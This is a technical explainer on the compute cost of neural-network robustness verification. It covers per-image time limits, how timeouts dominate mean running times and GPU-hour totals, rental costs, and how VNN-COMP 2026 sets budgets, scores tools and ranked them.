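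De Palma avoids this by applying the limit to the image and merging all rivals into one problem. The verifier needs the smallest of the nine score differences, and ReLUs can compute a minimum exactly, for example through

min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a)

De Palma therefore appends a small ReLU network that outputs the smallest difference, and the verifier bounds that single output. The added ReLUs may also be unstable and need splitting. On TinyImageNet and downscaled ImageNet, De Palma keeps the added network small by leaving out rival classes that a quick bound has already ruled out.

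Kaulen and colleagues state their limit in wall-clock (elapsed) time. Two GPUs working on one image for 1,000 seconds use 2,000 GPU-seconds, while four images sharing one GPU for the same period get about 250 each. Even with one GPU per image, a faster GPU bounds more subproblems before the limit. De Palma used six GPU models, from the GTX 1080 Ti to the A100, with the same 600-second limit. On a GPU that runs the verifier twice as fast, 600 seconds allow as much search as 1,200 on the slower one. C(T) therefore depends on the hardware as well as on T, and a paper that gives only the limit doesn't fully specify the compute budget.

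The attack takes time as well. Ferrari and colleagues ran two versions of PGD before certification, each with five restarts of 50 steps against every rival class. For a ten-class dataset, that makes 4,500 steps per image. A robust image goes through all of them, because the attack stops early only if it succeeds. Suppose this takes five seconds. Counting those seconds towards a 1,000-second limit hardly matters, but counting them towards a ten-second limit halves the time left for the proof.

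Some images stay undecided for reasons other than the time limit. If 30 of the 100 undecided images in the example had exhausted the GPU's memory, a longer limit alone would help with at most 70. A longer limit may also turn some timeouts into memory failures, since a long search can accumulate many open subproblems. When competing tools crashed or ran out of memory on an entire network, Ferrari and colleagues left the entry in their table blank. Counting those images as undecided would have given a certified accuracy near zero, which a reader could easily mistake for the result of a slow search.

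### Why the mean running time depends on the limit

Papers usually report a mean running time next to the certified accuracy. Let tᵢ be the time that image i would need without any limit. The reported mean is then

mean(T) = (1/N) × the sum of min(tᵢ, T) over all images

Every timeout enters this sum as exactly T, however long the image would really have taken. Return to the example and suppose that the 900 finished images took ten seconds each on average:

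| | Limit 1,000 s | Limit 2,000 s |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the 900 easier images | 9,000 s | 9,000 s |
| Time on the 3 images decided later | 3,000 s | 4,500 s |
| Time on the 97 images never decided | 97,000 s | 194,000 s |
| Mean per image | 109 s | 207.5 s |
| Certified accuracy | 60.0% | 60.2% |

Doubling the limit raises the mean time per image by 90% and certified accuracy by 0.2 points. The three additional answers take another 27 hours on one GPU. With 10% of images undecided, each second added to the limit raises the mean by at most a tenth of a second, whether or not it produces any proofs.

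If timeouts are left out of the mean, a verifier that solved only easy images would look very fast. In the example, the mean over solved images rises from 10 seconds at the shorter limit to 15 at the longer one, because the three images solved only at the longer limit are slow. It is better to compare two verifiers image by image, or at least on images that both solve.

Ferrari and colleagues write that timeouts "dominate the mean" in their comparison of branching rules. When ACS replaced BaBSR on ResNet6-A, the mean time fell by only 12%, or 26 seconds, and the number of undecided images fell from 28 to 24. If every undecided image ran to the 600-second limit, the four fewer timeouts account for 24 of the 26 seconds, and the mean reflects almost none of the speed-up on the other images.

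Their cost-adjusted rule, CAB, shows the same effect. Adding it to ACS sped up verification on every property, by about 50% on average, but reduced the mean time on ResNet6-A by only 8%.

Because the mean time depends on the limit, a researcher can choose the limit to produce a particular mean. Ferrari and colleagues did this for four networks, setting limits of 360 or 2,000 seconds so that MN-BaB's mean times would roughly match those Wang and colleagues had published for β-CROWN. This is a sensible way to compare certified accuracies at a similar average time, but the means are then no evidence that either tool is faster. The match was close on a small CIFAR-10 network, where both tools averaged 18 seconds, but not on MNIST's ConvBig, where MN-BaB averaged between 21 and 46 seconds, depending on the branching rule, and β-CROWN averaged 78.

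### Which limits do papers use?

Like MTL-IBP, the certified-training methods SABR and TAPS combine attacks with IBP. SABR applies IBP to a small box around an attacked image rather than to the whole ball, and TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. Mao and colleagues complain that papers in this field often quote each other's certified accuracies despite using different verifiers and compute budgets. They trained networks with all three methods and certified them under the same time limit. De Palma, and separately Kaulen and colleagues, later did the same for SABR and MTL-IBP, each using a different verifier from Mao and colleagues.

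The table also includes *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024), which studies a related property, the number of images in a group that stay correctly classified when an attacker adds the same perturbation to all of them.

| Evaluation | Verifier | Limit per image | Hardware | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari and colleagues | MN-BaB | 360 to 2,000 s, depending on the network | one RTX 2080 Ti, 16 CPU cores | first 1,000, or first 100 for the ResNets |
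| Mao and colleagues | IBP and CROWN-IBP, then MN-BaB | 1,000 s | one RTX 2080 Ti or one L4 | 10,000; first 10 for networks trained only on attacks |
| Xu and Singh | RACoon (incomplete) | none stated | one RTX 3090, 16-core CPU | full test sets, in groups of five |
| De Palma | IBP and CROWN, then OVAL | 600 s | one GPU of six possible models, 6 to 12 CPU cores | 10,000; 50,000 for downscaled ImageNet; first 500 for teachers |
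| Kaulen and colleagues | α,β-CROWN | 1,000 s; 300 s for MNIST and for alternative architectures | machines of the German AI service centre WestAI | full test sets |

De Palma ran OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, with bounds of the α,β-CROWN type. Kaulen and colleagues chose the shorter limit on MNIST to save compute and expect that a 1,000-second limit would have given somewhat higher certified accuracies there.

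Xu and Singh report the GPU and a total of about 11 hours per CIFAR-10 network, but no time limit. That total averages about four seconds per image, and the limit can't be recovered from the average. The omission matters less for an incomplete verifier, which may stop on its own after a fixed amount of work. De Palma names all six GPU models but doesn't say which networks ran on which, so the 600-second limit doesn't correspond to a known amount of computation for any network.

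Sources disagree on the time limit used in the 2024 paper that introduced MTL-IBP. De Palma, its first author, gives 1,800 seconds, while Kaulen and colleagues cite the paper for a limit of 1,000 seconds. The first author's figure is more likely to be right.

These differences also affect comparisons between methods. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, De Palma lists 64.60% for the new method, CC-Dist, 64.41% for Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network, and 63.78% for CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP, from the 2024 paper. The time limits were 600, 1,000 and probably 1,800 seconds, respectively. CC-Dist has the highest figure despite the shortest limit, and more time could only raise it. Leaving aside differences in hardware and verifier, it would therefore also lead if all three methods had a limit of 600 or 1,000 seconds. At 1,800 seconds, either CC-Dist or MTL-IBP could lead, because they are only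 19 images apart and the MTL-IBP network still had 328 undecided images at its 1,000-second limit.

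## How many GPU-hours does a test set take?

With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 10,000 images take at most 2,778 hours (116 days) on one GPU. Networks from certified training usually take far less, from under 8 hours to about 150, because the verifier decides most of their images within seconds. A small number of images that reach or nearly reach the limit take up most of this time, so the total depends mainly on how many of them the test set has.

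### Six networks and 60,000 images

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 images to select 60 instances for VNN-COMP 2026. Ladner and colleagues describe the run, which covered six networks trained with MTL-IBP, three of them ordinary CNN-7s and three wider versions. The last column below multiplies the number of timeouts by 1,000 seconds to show how much time the timeouts alone can take.

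| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Hours spent on timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 | 183 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 | 398 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 | 37 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 | 66 |
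| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 | 111 |
| Total | | | | 2,994 | 832 |

The 2,994 timeouts took about 832 hours, or almost 35 days on one GPU. The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 accounts for nearly half of that.

The overall timeout rate of 5% understates the problem because the networks misclassify 23,306 of the 60,000 images, which need no search. Of the 36,694 correctly classified images, the verifier proved 25,257 robust and timed out on 2,994, or about one in twelve. The other 8,443 runs ended before the limit without a proof, presumably almost all with a counterexample. For the wide network at 2/255, the verifier timed out on one in six correctly classified images.

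The total must be higher than 832 hours, but Ladner and colleagues don't report the time for the 57,006 runs that finished. At an average of ten seconds each, those would add 158 hours. The competition report doesn't name the GPU either, but Nvidia H100s are a reasonable guess because Kaulen used them in two other verification studies.

More accurate networks can also take longer to certify. The MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained for the same radius of 2/255 had a standard accuracy of 78.82% and left 328 images undecided at the same limit, so its timeouts took about 91 hours. The newer CNN-7 has a standard accuracy of 83.54% and twice as many timeouts. The two evaluations used different verifiers, so the network may not explain the whole difference.

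### Whole test sets on an H100

Kaulen and colleagues published much fuller timings with their 2026 comparison of certified-training methods. For each method, they searched for training settings that balanced standard and certified accuracy well, then certified the best networks with α,β-CROWN. Each run used one H100 and 14 CPU cores, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table converts their mean times per image into hours for a test set of 10,000 images. The CROWN-IBP column covers networks trained with CROWN-IBP bounds.

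| Dataset and radius | MTL-IBP | SABR | CROWN-IBP | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 132 h | 145 h | 75 h | 21 h |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 33 h | 43 h | 25 h | 38 h |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 104 h | 127 h | 42 h | 45 h |

Each entry is an average over 2 to 13 networks with different trade-offs, so small differences between methods mean little. Certifying all 110 networks took about 7,200 hours, or 300 days on one GPU.

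For MTL-IBP, verification took a quarter as long at 8/255 as at 2/255, even though the verifier has to rule out many more perturbed images at the larger radius. Kaulen and colleagues explain that complete verification improves most on incomplete methods at 2/255, while on the other benchmarks the incomplete methods often certify most of the provably robust images alone. Their sample training settings for MTL-IBP fit this explanation. The IBP loss makes up 0.001 or 0.002 of the total weight at 2/255 and between 0.216 and 0.5 at 8/255. Training for the larger radius therefore puts far more pressure on the network to have tight interval bounds, which leave less work for branch and bound.

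Most of the hours at 2/255 come from slow images. With a limit of 100 seconds per image, the ten MTL-IBP networks would have taken 208 hours in total instead of 1,311 at the full limit, and the eleven SABR networks 227 hours instead of 1,585. These are reductions by factors of 6.3 and 7.0, although Kaulen and colleagues write "more than 10x". About 84% of the time on the MTL-IBP networks came after an image's first 100 seconds. Each image can add at most 900 seconds after that point, so an average of at least 440 images per network must have run past it.

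Certifying networks can take longer than finding them. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the search for training settings took 237 hours, with a budget of 300 training runs, and certifying ten of the resulting networks took 1,315 hours. On TinyImageNet, where training is slower and only two MTL-IBP networks made the final selection, the search took 1,577 hours and certification took 208.

An easier dataset can still take a lot of GPU time. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, Kaulen and colleagues reduced the time limit to 300 seconds. The seven SABR networks took 13 hours each on average, but the two MTL-IBP networks took 153 hours each. That is longer than MTL-IBP networks took on CIFAR-10 at either radius, even though the time limit there was higher.

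Other papers on certified training report totals in a similar range, such as Xu and Singh's 11 hours per CIFAR-10 network. With the 600-second limit, De Palma reports running times from under 8 hours for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to roughly 12 days for downscaled ImageNet. The ImageNet total is long because the dataset has 50,000 images, which take about 21 seconds each on average. That is less than the 37 seconds per image that Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks averaged on TinyImageNet.

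These totals also limit how many images can have timed out. Eight hours is 48 times the 600-second limit, and the CIFAR-10 run took less than that, so fewer than 48 of its 10,000 images can have timed out. For downscaled ImageNet, the same calculation gives at most about 1,730 images, or 3.5%.

Verification takes much more GPU time when networks have not had certified training. De Palma ran the verifier on only 500 images for each teacher network, trained on attacks alone, because of the computation required. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 73.26% of the test images withstood AutoAttack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the 500. If the roughly 72% of images that withstood the attack but were not certified all ran to the 600-second limit, the 500 images would take about 60 hours and the full test set about 1,200 hours, or 50 days, nearly all of it without a result.

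### How much of the time goes to unsolved instances?

In a 2025 paper on stopping hopeless runs early, Kaulen and colleagues measured α,β-CROWN, Oval and VeriNet on the same machines. Unlike the other two, VeriNet calls a linear programming solver and spreads its work over several CPU processes, which can use the GPU for tensor operations. Every run had one H100 with 80 GB of memory, 28 CPU cores and a limit of 600 seconds per instance.

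The first five benchmarks in the table use the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 of a test set, which is CIFAR-10 for ResNet 2B and MNIST for the other four. The remaining six benchmarks have 500 instances each, generated with the selection rules of earlier VNN-COMP rounds. The fourth column gives the estimated share of α,β-CROWN's time spent on unsolved instances, assuming each ran for the full 600 seconds. A dash means the tool did not support the network.

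| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN: solved, GPU-hours | Share on unsolved | VeriNet: solved, GPU-hours | Oval: solved, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 100 | 960 | 868 in 31.44 h | 49% | 580 in 66.65 h | 430 in 90.77 h |
| 8 100 | 947 | 767 in 41.32 h | 73% | 501 in 76.64 h | 387 in 94.69 h |
| Conv Big | 929 | 918 in 1.50 h | 122% | 868 in 11.29 h | 842 in 15.34 h |
| Conv Small | 980 | 979 in 1.26 h | 13% | 931 in 11.96 h | 958 in 6.06 h |
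| ResNet 2B | 703 | 619 in 15.16 h | 92% | 576 in 22.72 h | – |
| Marabou | 500 | 193 in 51.73 h | 99% | 176 in 54.28 h | 187 in 53.32 h |
| Oval21 | 500 | 210 in 50.47 h | 96% | 158 in 58.45 h | 201 in 52.50 h |
| ViT | 500 | 251 in 41.86 h | 99% | – | – |
| SRI ResNet A | 500 | 198 in 51.74 h | 97% | 133 in 62.01 h | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 361 in 24.73 h | 94% | 279 in 40.25 h | – |
| TinyImageNet | 500 | 421 in 14.63 h | 90% | 356 in 29.47 h | – |

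A share of 122% is impossible, so the assumption must be wrong for Conv Big. Its 11 unsolved instances would have taken 1.83 hours at 600 seconds each, but the whole benchmark took 1.50 hours. Some of those runs must have stopped before the limit, perhaps because they crashed or ran out of memory. The same may have happened on other benchmarks, so the other percentages are upper estimates.

Even so, unsolved instances clearly account for most of the time on the harder benchmarks. In Marabou, a set of CIFAR-10 properties that shares its name with another verifier, 307 of 500 instances went unsolved. At the full limit, these would take 51.2 of the 51.7 hours, leaving an average of about ten seconds for each solved instance. Kaulen and colleagues note that the tools solved most Marabou instances very quickly or not at all. Only 11 to 15 of the solved instances, depending on the tool, took more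 than ten seconds.

α,β-CROWN used 326 GPU-hours over all eleven benchmarks. Up to 289 of those hours went to the 1,734 unsolved instances. The 5,785 solved instances took the rest, at least 37 hours, which is an average of at least 23 seconds each.

Network size is again a poor predictor of verification time. α,β-CROWN took an average of 157 seconds per instance on "8 100", a small fully connected network with ordinary training, and 6 seconds on Conv Big, a convolutional network with certified training and far more neurons. Conv Big was faster even though its MNIST perturbation radius was 0.3, compared with 0.026 for "8 100".

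GPU time also depends on how the instances were chosen. The ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude every image that an attack or a quick bound could decide, and Oval21 uses a radius found by searching for one at which both methods fail. A full test set contains many easy images, so multiplying the 14.63 hours for 500 TinyImageNet instances by 20 would not give the time for a test set of 10,000. The ResNet 2B sample allows a better estimate because it includes every correctly classified image among the first 1,000. If the rest of the test set is similar, certifying all 10,000 images would take about 152 hours on an H100, roughly as long as for the SABR networks above but with a shorter time limit.

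α,β-CROWN used the fewest hours on every benchmark and also solved the most instances. The two results are closely linked, because timeouts dominate the totals. On "5 100", VeriNet left 380 instances unsolved and Oval 530, compared with 92 for α,β-CROWN, and this accounts for almost all of the difference in hours. On Marabou, where all three tools left more than 300 unsolved, their totals were within 5% of each other.

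Of the other two tools, VeriNet solved more instances on the two fully connected networks and on Conv Big, while Oval solved more on Conv Small, Marabou and Oval21. Kaulen and colleagues ran each tool with the settings its developers had submitted to VNN-COMP, so the results depend on the developers' tuning as well as the algorithms.

### Earlier tools and earlier hardware

Tjeng and colleagues measured MIPVerify's speed on eight CPUs. At those rates, verifying 10,000 MNIST images would take just under 10 hours for their network that used certified training, 16 days for the same architecture trained on attacked images, and 36 days for their 500-ReLU network.

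GPU-based bounds made such runs much shorter. On Wang and colleagues' 100 CIFAR-10 properties, branch and bound with linear programs took 66 hours in total, while β-CROWN with filtered smart branching took 3.3 hours. The real speed-up was probably larger, because the one-hour limit cut off 36 of the linear-programming runs. It also cut off three β-CROWN runs, which took 3 of the 3.3 hours.

At the mean times Ferrari and colleagues report, 1,000 images take about 5 hours with either MN-BaB or β-CROWN on the small convolutional CIFAR-10 network. On MNIST's ConvBig, the same number takes between 6 and 13 hours with MN-BaB and about 22 with β-CROWN. On the harder ResNet6-A, MN-BaB took 4.7 hours for 100 images with its best settings. At that rate, the full test set would take 474 hours, which helps explain why they used only 100 images.

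The Conv Big network in the table of 2025 timings appears to be the same ConvBig. In that table, α,β-CROWN took 1.5 hours for 929 images, or about 6 seconds per image, compared with the 78 seconds published for β-CROWN in 2021. The GPU, the software and possibly the time limit changed between the two measurements, so it is impossible to tell how much of the thirteenfold reduction comes from better algorithms.

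### What does it cost in money?

GPU rental prices differ between providers and change often, but a round figure gives the order of magnitude. Suppose an H100, with its share of CPU cores and memory, rents for $3 an hour:

| Run | H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One timeout at 1,000 seconds | 0.28 | $0.83 |
| One MTL-IBP network, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 132 | about $395 |
| The 2,994 timeouts in the 60,000-image run, if on H100s | 832 | about $2,500 |
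| All 110 networks in the 2026 comparison | 7,202 | about $21,600 |

At this price, the average solved instance in the 2025 measurements costs about two cents, and a timeout at the 600-second limit costs 50 cents. Most research groups can afford hundreds of dollars for one network, but a paper usually needs more than one. The 2026 comparison also covered MNIST and four other CNN architectures with a 300-second limit, which took another 5,600 GPU-hours and brought the total to about 12,800, or $38,000. This total excludes the networks that Kaulen and colleagues certified to test the effect of tuning on a separate validation set.

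Mao and colleagues attribute the habit of quoting other papers' certified accuracies to high computational demands. Kaulen and colleagues warn that only groups with access to large computing facilities may be able to evaluate certified training fairly. They advise the field to aim for networks that take little computation to verify, rather than using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

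Ladner and colleagues write that running every tool in the competition on rented Amazon Web Services machines has also become expensive as more teams enter more benchmarks. The organisers therefore published their evaluation platform so that teams can test their tools on their own servers before submitting them. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computation in 2026.

### Why hours on different GPUs don't compare directly

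A faster GPU does more work per hour but may barely reduce the total GPU-hours. Suppose a GPU twice as fast as the H100 solved the same 193 Marabou instances in half the time and no others. The benchmark would take 51.4 hours instead of 51.7, because the unsolved instances would still run for 600 seconds each. The faster GPU would do more search in those 600 seconds, so two runs with almost the same number of GPU-hours can involve very different amounts of computation.

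GPU memory also affects running time because it limits batch size. In the 2026 comparison, Kaulen and colleagues used the largest batches their hardware could hold: 1,024 subproblems for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, 512 for the wide version and 16 on TinyImageNet. The RTX 2080 Ti that Ferrari and colleagues used has 11 GB of memory, about a seventh of the 80 GB on the H100s in the 2025 measurements. It would therefore need smaller batches, which would make verification slower even if the card did arithmetic as fast as an H100.

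The CPU also does part of the computation in many GPU-hours. On the "5 100" and "8 100" networks, Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN spent up to the first 240 seconds of each run tightening bounds with mixed-integer programs, which run on the CPU. VeriNet's linear programs also depend on the CPU. The 2025 measurements had 28 CPU cores per H100, compared with 14 per GPU for the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 comparison and 6 to 12 for De Palma's runs. Replacing only the GPU might have little effect on runs that depend on the CPU.

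Starting the program takes time too. On tiny test networks in VNN-COMP 2026, where there was almost nothing to verify, α,β-CROWN took at least 5.6 seconds per instance. Restarting it for each of 10,000 images would add about 16 hours, twice as long as De Palma's fastest test sets took in total. A script that loads the network once and then goes through the images avoids most of this startup time.

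The GPU model alone explains little about how long certification takes. De Palma's runs for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 took less than 8 hours on GPUs no newer than the A100, the predecessor of the H100. Verifying Kaulen and colleagues' networks for the same radius took an average of 25 to 43 hours on H100s, depending on the training method. Their longer time limit explains part of the difference, since each timeout took 1,000 seconds instead of 600. The networks and verifiers also differed.

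One way to compare different kinds of hardware is by price. VNN-COMP lets each team choose between three rented machines of equal cost: one with a V100 GPU and 8 virtual CPUs, one with an A10G GPU and 32 virtual CPUs, and one with 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU. In 2026, ten of the thirteen teams chose the A10G machine, and the other three chose the one without a GPU.

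## How does VNN-COMP set time limits, and what does its score measure?

In VNN-COMP, whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, and the organisers cap the sum of those limits at six hours. A tool earns the same points for any correct proof or counterexample it returns within the limit, and loses points for a wrong answer. The proposers also choose the images and often leave out the easy ones, so the share of instances a tool solves is not a certified accuracy.

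### Six hours per benchmark

A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one network with 200 test images. Under the 2026 rules, which Ladner and colleagues describe, a benchmark's proposer sets a time limit in seconds for each instance, and the limits may differ. Running every instance to its limit on one machine should take no more than six hours, which is enough for six instances of an hour each or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each.

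Proposers therefore have to trade the number of images against the time per image. The TinyImageNet benchmark has 200 images with 100 seconds each, for a total of 5.6 hours. At the 1,000-second limit common in papers on certified training, only 21 images would fit under the cap. A full test set of 10,000 images would leave about two seconds for each.

The table shows some of the budgets in the regular track, the larger of the competition's two divisions. The last column gives the budget divided by the number of instances. A tool that timed out on every instance in the track would need 132.2 hours.

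| Benchmark | Instances | Budget | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 6.0 h | 20 s |
| CORA | 180 | 1.5 h | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 5.6 h | 100 s |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 6.0 h | 116 s |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 6.0 h | 360 s |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 11.5 h | 600 s |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 15.0 h | 900 s |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 6.0 h | 1,200 s |
| All 24 benchmarks | 3,373 | 132.2 h | 141 s |

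Two benchmarks exceed the cap. LinearizeNN, which tests a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, has a budget of 15 hours. The budget for ml4acopf, which tests networks that predict how to run a power grid, is 11.5 hours. Ladner and colleagues don't explain the exceptions. The extra time probably made little difference on LinearizeNN, where nine tools solved all 60 instances.

Some limits follow directly from the six-hour cap. ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision, has a limit of 116 seconds, which is six hours divided by its 186 instances. Early verifiers needed from seconds to days to check its properties, and some runs never finished. For TLLVerifyBench, a set of synthetic networks, a script takes a given time limit and adds networks until they fill the six hours.

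Start-up time could use up much of a short time limit, so the organisers run each tool on tiny networks, take its shortest time as overhead, and adjust its limits to compensate. In 2026 the overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. Without the adjustment, ACT would lose more than half of the 20 seconds allowed for each safeNLP instance. The adjustment doesn't cover the extra time a tool may need to load a large network.

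Most teams chose the A10G GPU, which has 24 GB of memory, less than a third as much as the H100s used for the 2025 timings. A verifier in the competition can therefore probably search less in 100 seconds than it could on the H100s.

### Ten points for an answer, minus 150 for a mistake

A correct proof earns 10 points, and so does a correct counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150 points, enough to cancel 15 correct ones. A timeout, a crash or an answer of "unknown" earns nothing. The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark:

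benchmark score = 100 × the tool's points / the highest points of any tool

A tool with negative points on a benchmark scores zero for it. The overall score is the sum of the benchmark scores, so the regular track has a maximum of 2,400.

Because every benchmark has the same weight, the value of a single instance varies widely between benchmarks. An instance is worth 5.6 points of the overall score in VGGNet16 but less than 0.1 in safeNLP. In 2026, α,β-CROWN finished 65.4 points ahead of the runner-up, Vibecheck. More than half of that lead, 38.9 points, came from a benchmark on traffic sign recognition, where α,β-CROWN found 14 more counterexamples than Vibecheck. In safeNLP, 14 instances would have been worth 1.3 points.

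Penalties also affect the ranking. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances but gave 86 wrong answers, which left it with −3,270 points and a benchmark score of zero. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark and finished third overall instead of fourth, one point ahead of PyRAT.

The scoring gives developers a reason to be careful. On SoundnessBench, a set of instances with deliberately hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 instances and Vibecheck solved 53. Vibecheck won the benchmark by 530 points to 440 because α,β-CROWN was penalized for one mistake.

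### How do the organisers know that an answer is wrong?

For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample. The organisers run the network on that input, and if the result violates the property, the tools that reported a proof lose 150 points. A tool therefore loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

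So "verified" in the results means something weaker than a proof. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited it with 204 of these answers, including 115 on ACAS Xu, because no other tool refuted them.

A more consequential case is ViT, a benchmark of 200 CIFAR-10 instances on small vision transformers. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 properties hold. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, proved 123, and no other tool proved more than 111. ACT's result looks suspicious, though all 200 properties may be true. ACT solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances and gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks. The proposers had removed almost every ViT image for which an attack finds a counterexample, so they warn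 that the benchmark may not expose soundness errors. Each tool's benchmark score is a percentage of the highest point total, so ACT's 2,000 points lowered α,β-CROWN's score from 100 to 61.5.

Benchmarks with known answers, such as SAT ReLU, would help here. SAT ReLU's proposer generated 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, and turned each into a network much as in the NP-completeness proof. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore scoring such benchmarks against the known answers.

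*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and not on another. The organisers published two rankings, one with no tolerance and one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, and these contradicted more claimed proofs. SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437, and NNV and nnenum, in fifth and sixth place, swapped positions.

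Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose network output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴ still earns full points, but it can't cause another tool to lose 150 points.

### What changed between 2021 and 2026?

The competition began in 2020. The organisers introduced standard file formats and standard hardware in 2021, and automated evaluation in 2022. They have raised the penalty for wrong answers since 2022.

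Earlier rounds gave bonus points for speed. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) state in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the 2024 round had no time bonus, "as opposed to previous years". The 2025 report repeats that phrase, although the bonus had already ended by then. The 2026 result tables still have a column for the fastest answers, but it contains only zeros.

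VNN-COMP kept the same time limit of six hours per benchmark and the same choice of three machines in its last three rounds, although the field changed a great deal.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks in the regular track | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Benchmarks in the extended track | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Ranked tools | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| Tools on the machine without a GPU | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Best place of such a tool | 2nd | 3rd | 9th |

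VNN-COMP has split its benchmarks into two tracks since 2024. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if at least one does. In 2024, tools on the CPU machine took second to fifth place. PyRAT was the best of the CPU tools in both 2024 and 2025. It moved to the GPU machine in 2026 and came third again.

Without a time bonus, speed affects the score only by determining whether a tool finishes within the limit. On a typical ACAS Xu instance in 2026, α,β-CROWN took 1.7 seconds and SobolBox took 66, and both earned 10 points. A developer loses no points by using most of the limit for a longer attack or tighter initial bounds, as long as the answer arrives in time. The score is therefore a poor guide to how many GPU-hours a tool would need for a whole test set.

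### Which images enter a benchmark?

With room for only a few hundred images, proposers avoid instances that every tool can solve. The α,β-CROWN team drew 100 CIFAR-100 images for each of two networks after removing every image that plain CROWN, a single pass of linear bounds, can certify. About 18% of the remaining instances have known counterexamples, and the team kept these instances to catch unsound tools. It filtered TinyImageNet in a similar way.

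For ViT, the team also removed every image on which an attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded. The remaining images have neither a quick proof nor a quick refutation, and a complete verifier is most useful on such images.

An invented example shows why the share solved on such a benchmark can't serve as a certified accuracy. Take two networks and 1,000 test images for each:

| | Network A | Network B |
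|---|---|---|
| Misclassified or broken by an attack | 600 | 600 |
| Certified by a quick bound | 300 | 50 |
| Left for the benchmark | 100 | 350 |
| Proved by a complete verifier | 40 | 140 |
| Share solved on the benchmark | 40% | 40% |
| Certified accuracy | 34% | 19% |

Both networks have the same benchmark result, although network A's certified accuracy is almost twice as high. To convert between the two figures, we would need to know how many images the proposers removed at each step.

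Counterexamples also count as solved instances, which widens the difference further. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 88.5% of the TinyImageNet instances, with 139 proofs and 38 counterexamples. It proved 69.5% of the instances, and even this is a share of the filtered images.

ReluSplitter is the benchmark least like a natural test set. It takes instances from older benchmarks and rewrites their networks to make previously stable neurons unstable, without changing the output for any input. The rewritten instances get three times the original time limit. They test how well a verifier handles extra unstable neurons, and their difficulty is partly artificial.

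### The 2026 results

α,β-CROWN won the regular track, as it had in 2024 and 2025. The table lists the top four tools and SuperSimple, which came ninth.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved | Share of 3,373 | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 94% | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92% | 0 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79% | 0 | 1,813.6 |
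| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 78% | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46% | 14 | 665.3 |

Vibecheck is a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. Bak also helps organise the competition. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including α-CROWN-style slopes and MILP, with its own GPU-based branch and bound. In its first competition, it solved only 56 fewer instances than a tool that several universities have developed for years, and no other tool refuted any of its answers.

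The two leading tools solved every instance on ten of the 24 benchmarks, including ACAS Xu and safeNLP. These benchmarks no longer distinguish the best tools from each other, though they can still distinguish weaker ones.

The totals don't measure progress from year to year either. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances in 2025 and NeuralSAT solved 2,437, but the regular track had only 16 benchmarks that year. Both the 2025 and 2026 reports suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress.

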